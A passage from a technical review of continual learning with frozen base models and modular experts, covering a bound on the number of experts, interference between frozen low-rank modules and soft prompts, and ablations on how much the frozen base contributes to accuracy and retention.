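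Eight experts and the frozen image encoder together have 551 million parameters, almost four times as many as the larger pretrained model that guides them. On four sets of medical and microscope images, COMET kept three or four experts for four tasks, so it saved few parameters when the tasks were dissimilar. Its accuracy on these images was 96.7%, compared with 93.2% for the best adapter method and 54.3% for plain fine-tuning.

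### Bounding the number of experts

COMET's guarantee assumes, as described earlier, that the system adds at most one expert per task, and only when the task is new. Let δₖ be the distance between task k's average features and those of the nearest existing expert. Task k counts as new if δₖ exceeds a fixed distance ε, and the first task is always new.

Let Iₖ be 1 if task k is new and 0 if it is not, and let Mₖ be the number of experts after task k. The two assumptions give

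Mₖ ≤ Mₖ₋₁ + Iₖ

Starting from M₀ = 0 and adding up K tasks gives M_K ≤ I₁ + … + I_K. The expected value of Iₖ is the probability that task k is new, so

E[M_K] ≤ Σₖ Pr(δₖ > ε)

Growth is therefore sublinear if new tasks become rare enough. Suppose task k is new with probability 1/√k. The expected number of experts is at most about 19 after 100 tasks and 199 after 10,000. If every task instead has a 20% chance of being new, the limit grows in proportion to the number of tasks, from 20 to 2,000.

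The number of experts has a fixed limit if a finite number of balls of radius ε/2 can cover all possible tasks. Two tasks in the same ball are at most ε apart, so once one of them has an expert, the other cannot count as new. Each ball therefore contains at most one task with its own expert.

The guarantee of slow growth does not cover sequences whose tasks keep moving further from all earlier ones, even in small steps. Suppose ε = 1 and each task lies 0.3 further along a straight line than the last. Every fourth task is then 1.2 from the nearest expert, so it counts as new and adds an expert, giving 2,500 experts after 10,000 tasks.

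COMET's controller follows the second assumption only approximately, so the sum must also include the probability that it keeps an expert for a task that is not new. If it kept an unnecessary expert for 5% of tasks, it would have 500 extra experts after 10,000 tasks.

The bound also does not constrain accuracy. Merging every task into a single expert satisfies it perfectly, but doing so made COMET far less accurate.

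### Interference between frozen modules

Freezing a module fixes its weights, but the network's output can still change when another module is added. Suppose a frozen layer outputs 1 for some input, and task A's low-rank update, also frozen, adds 2 to give the correct result of 3. If task B's update is also active and adds −0.5, the result is 2.5.

In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with prompts. They took four specialist versions of a small language model, each trained by reinforcement learning in one domain. For each specialist, they trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors that made the original frozen model imitate the specialist's correct answers. They then put the prompts one after another in front of each question, without further training.

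The average over the four domains rose as each prompt was added, from 50.41 with none to 60.99 with instruction following, 61.67 with science, 63.67 with code and 67.83 with mathematics. Individual skills did not always improve. Adding the code prompt cut the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 64.58, and adding mathematics then raised it to 68.42. Removing the mathematics prompt from the full set lowered the science score by 6.54 points but raised the code score by 1.87.

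Attention may explain part of this. The prompts act mainly through the attention they receive as the model generates its answer. Because attention weights sum to one, a new prompt takes weight from the old ones, as a new expert does in a softmax router.

The training method also mattered. Zhang and colleagues put unrelated text before the prompt in half of the training examples, so that the prompt would work alongside varied text. Without this step, the full set averaged 64.50 instead of 67.83.

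They also trained each new prompt with the earlier ones frozen in front of the question, so that the new prompt could adapt to them. Freezing the first prompt did not protect the skill it was trained for, instruction following, which fell to 52.71 after science and 50.88 after code, then partly recovered to 61.42 after mathematics.

The study's closest equivalent to multi-task training, a single model that learned from all four specialists, averaged 67.79, practically the same as the combined prompts. Low-rank modules trained on the same answers and then merged reached at most 66.19. Zhang and colleagues tested the combined prompts on one base model and four domains, so it is unknown whether the average would keep rising with 20 or 100 prompts.

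Choosing fewer modules limits interference but makes the system more dependent on its router. In *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026), a study of image classifiers with one low-rank module per task, summing all the modules reduced accuracy on early tasks more than routing did. Using the three best matches instead of one raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the ImageNet-R image collection but lowered it by 1.1 points on photographs of birds, where the router's first choice was already accurate.

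### How much the frozen base contributes

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIMoE-Adapters*, provide a useful breakdown for a frozen vision-language model that learned 11 image collections in sequence. These are the final accuracies, in per cent:

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 65.3 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 72.5 |
| Several experts with one shared router | 68.5 |
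| Several experts with one router per task | 85.6 |
| Full system, which also adds and removes experts | 89.0 |
| Separate full fine-tuning for each task | 89.2 |

The base alone accounts for almost three quarters of the final score. Giving each task its own router and identifying the task from the image's features produced most of the remaining gain. The full system also adds an expert when a frequently used one has unusually unstable gradients and removes experts that contribute little, which raised the score by another 3.4 points.

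New tasks in this system can use old experts, but Qin and colleagues did not test a version without this reuse, so its contribution is unknown. The full system matched separate networks but did not beat them, so any benefit from earlier tasks at most offset the limits of small modules.

How much the frozen base model contributes to performance varies widely. In the SETA experiments, the frozen Qwen3-4B with examples in its prompt came within 2 points of the full system and beat the shared adapter. For the two LLaMA models, the gap to the full system was about 18 points, so most of their improvement came from training.

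Evidence on reuse between modules is mixed. *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (2026) describes PROTEUS, in which each new low-rank module can reuse parts of earlier ones. Removing this reuse lowered final accuracy to 78.98%, but reusing all earlier parts equally also hurt performance, partly because the modules became too similar for the system to select the right one for each input. In MILE, modules trained sequentially on the three kinds of image averaged 71.16, slightly less than the 72.07 for modules trained independently.

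Retention may also come from pretraining rather than from freezing. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports almost no forgetting when a large pretrained robot model learned tasks one after another by plain fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which shows that separate modules are not always necessary. The fine-tuned policy in the CLARE experiments showed 75 to 95 points of forgetting on tasks from the same benchmark, LIBERO, but it was a different policy and learned from demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

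*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* does not fully separate the two explanations either. In one of its two large models, the vision and language parts were frozen, and in the other, the language and action parts were changed only through low-rank updates. The small policies that forgot more were trained in full, apart from a frozen text encoder.

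Freezing the base can also severely limit how well a model learns new tasks. *SPARE* (2026) compares training only new experts with training the base as well, using penalties that keep its features and movements close to their earlier values. Training the base raised success on new tasks from 47.9% to 69.3% on RoboTwin and from 8.0% to 37.8% on RoboCasa, both simulated robot benchmarks. Doubling the training time did not help the frozen version. On RoboTwin, freezing the base did not improve retention either, as success on old tasks was 60.0% with the frozen base and 62.0% with the trainable one.
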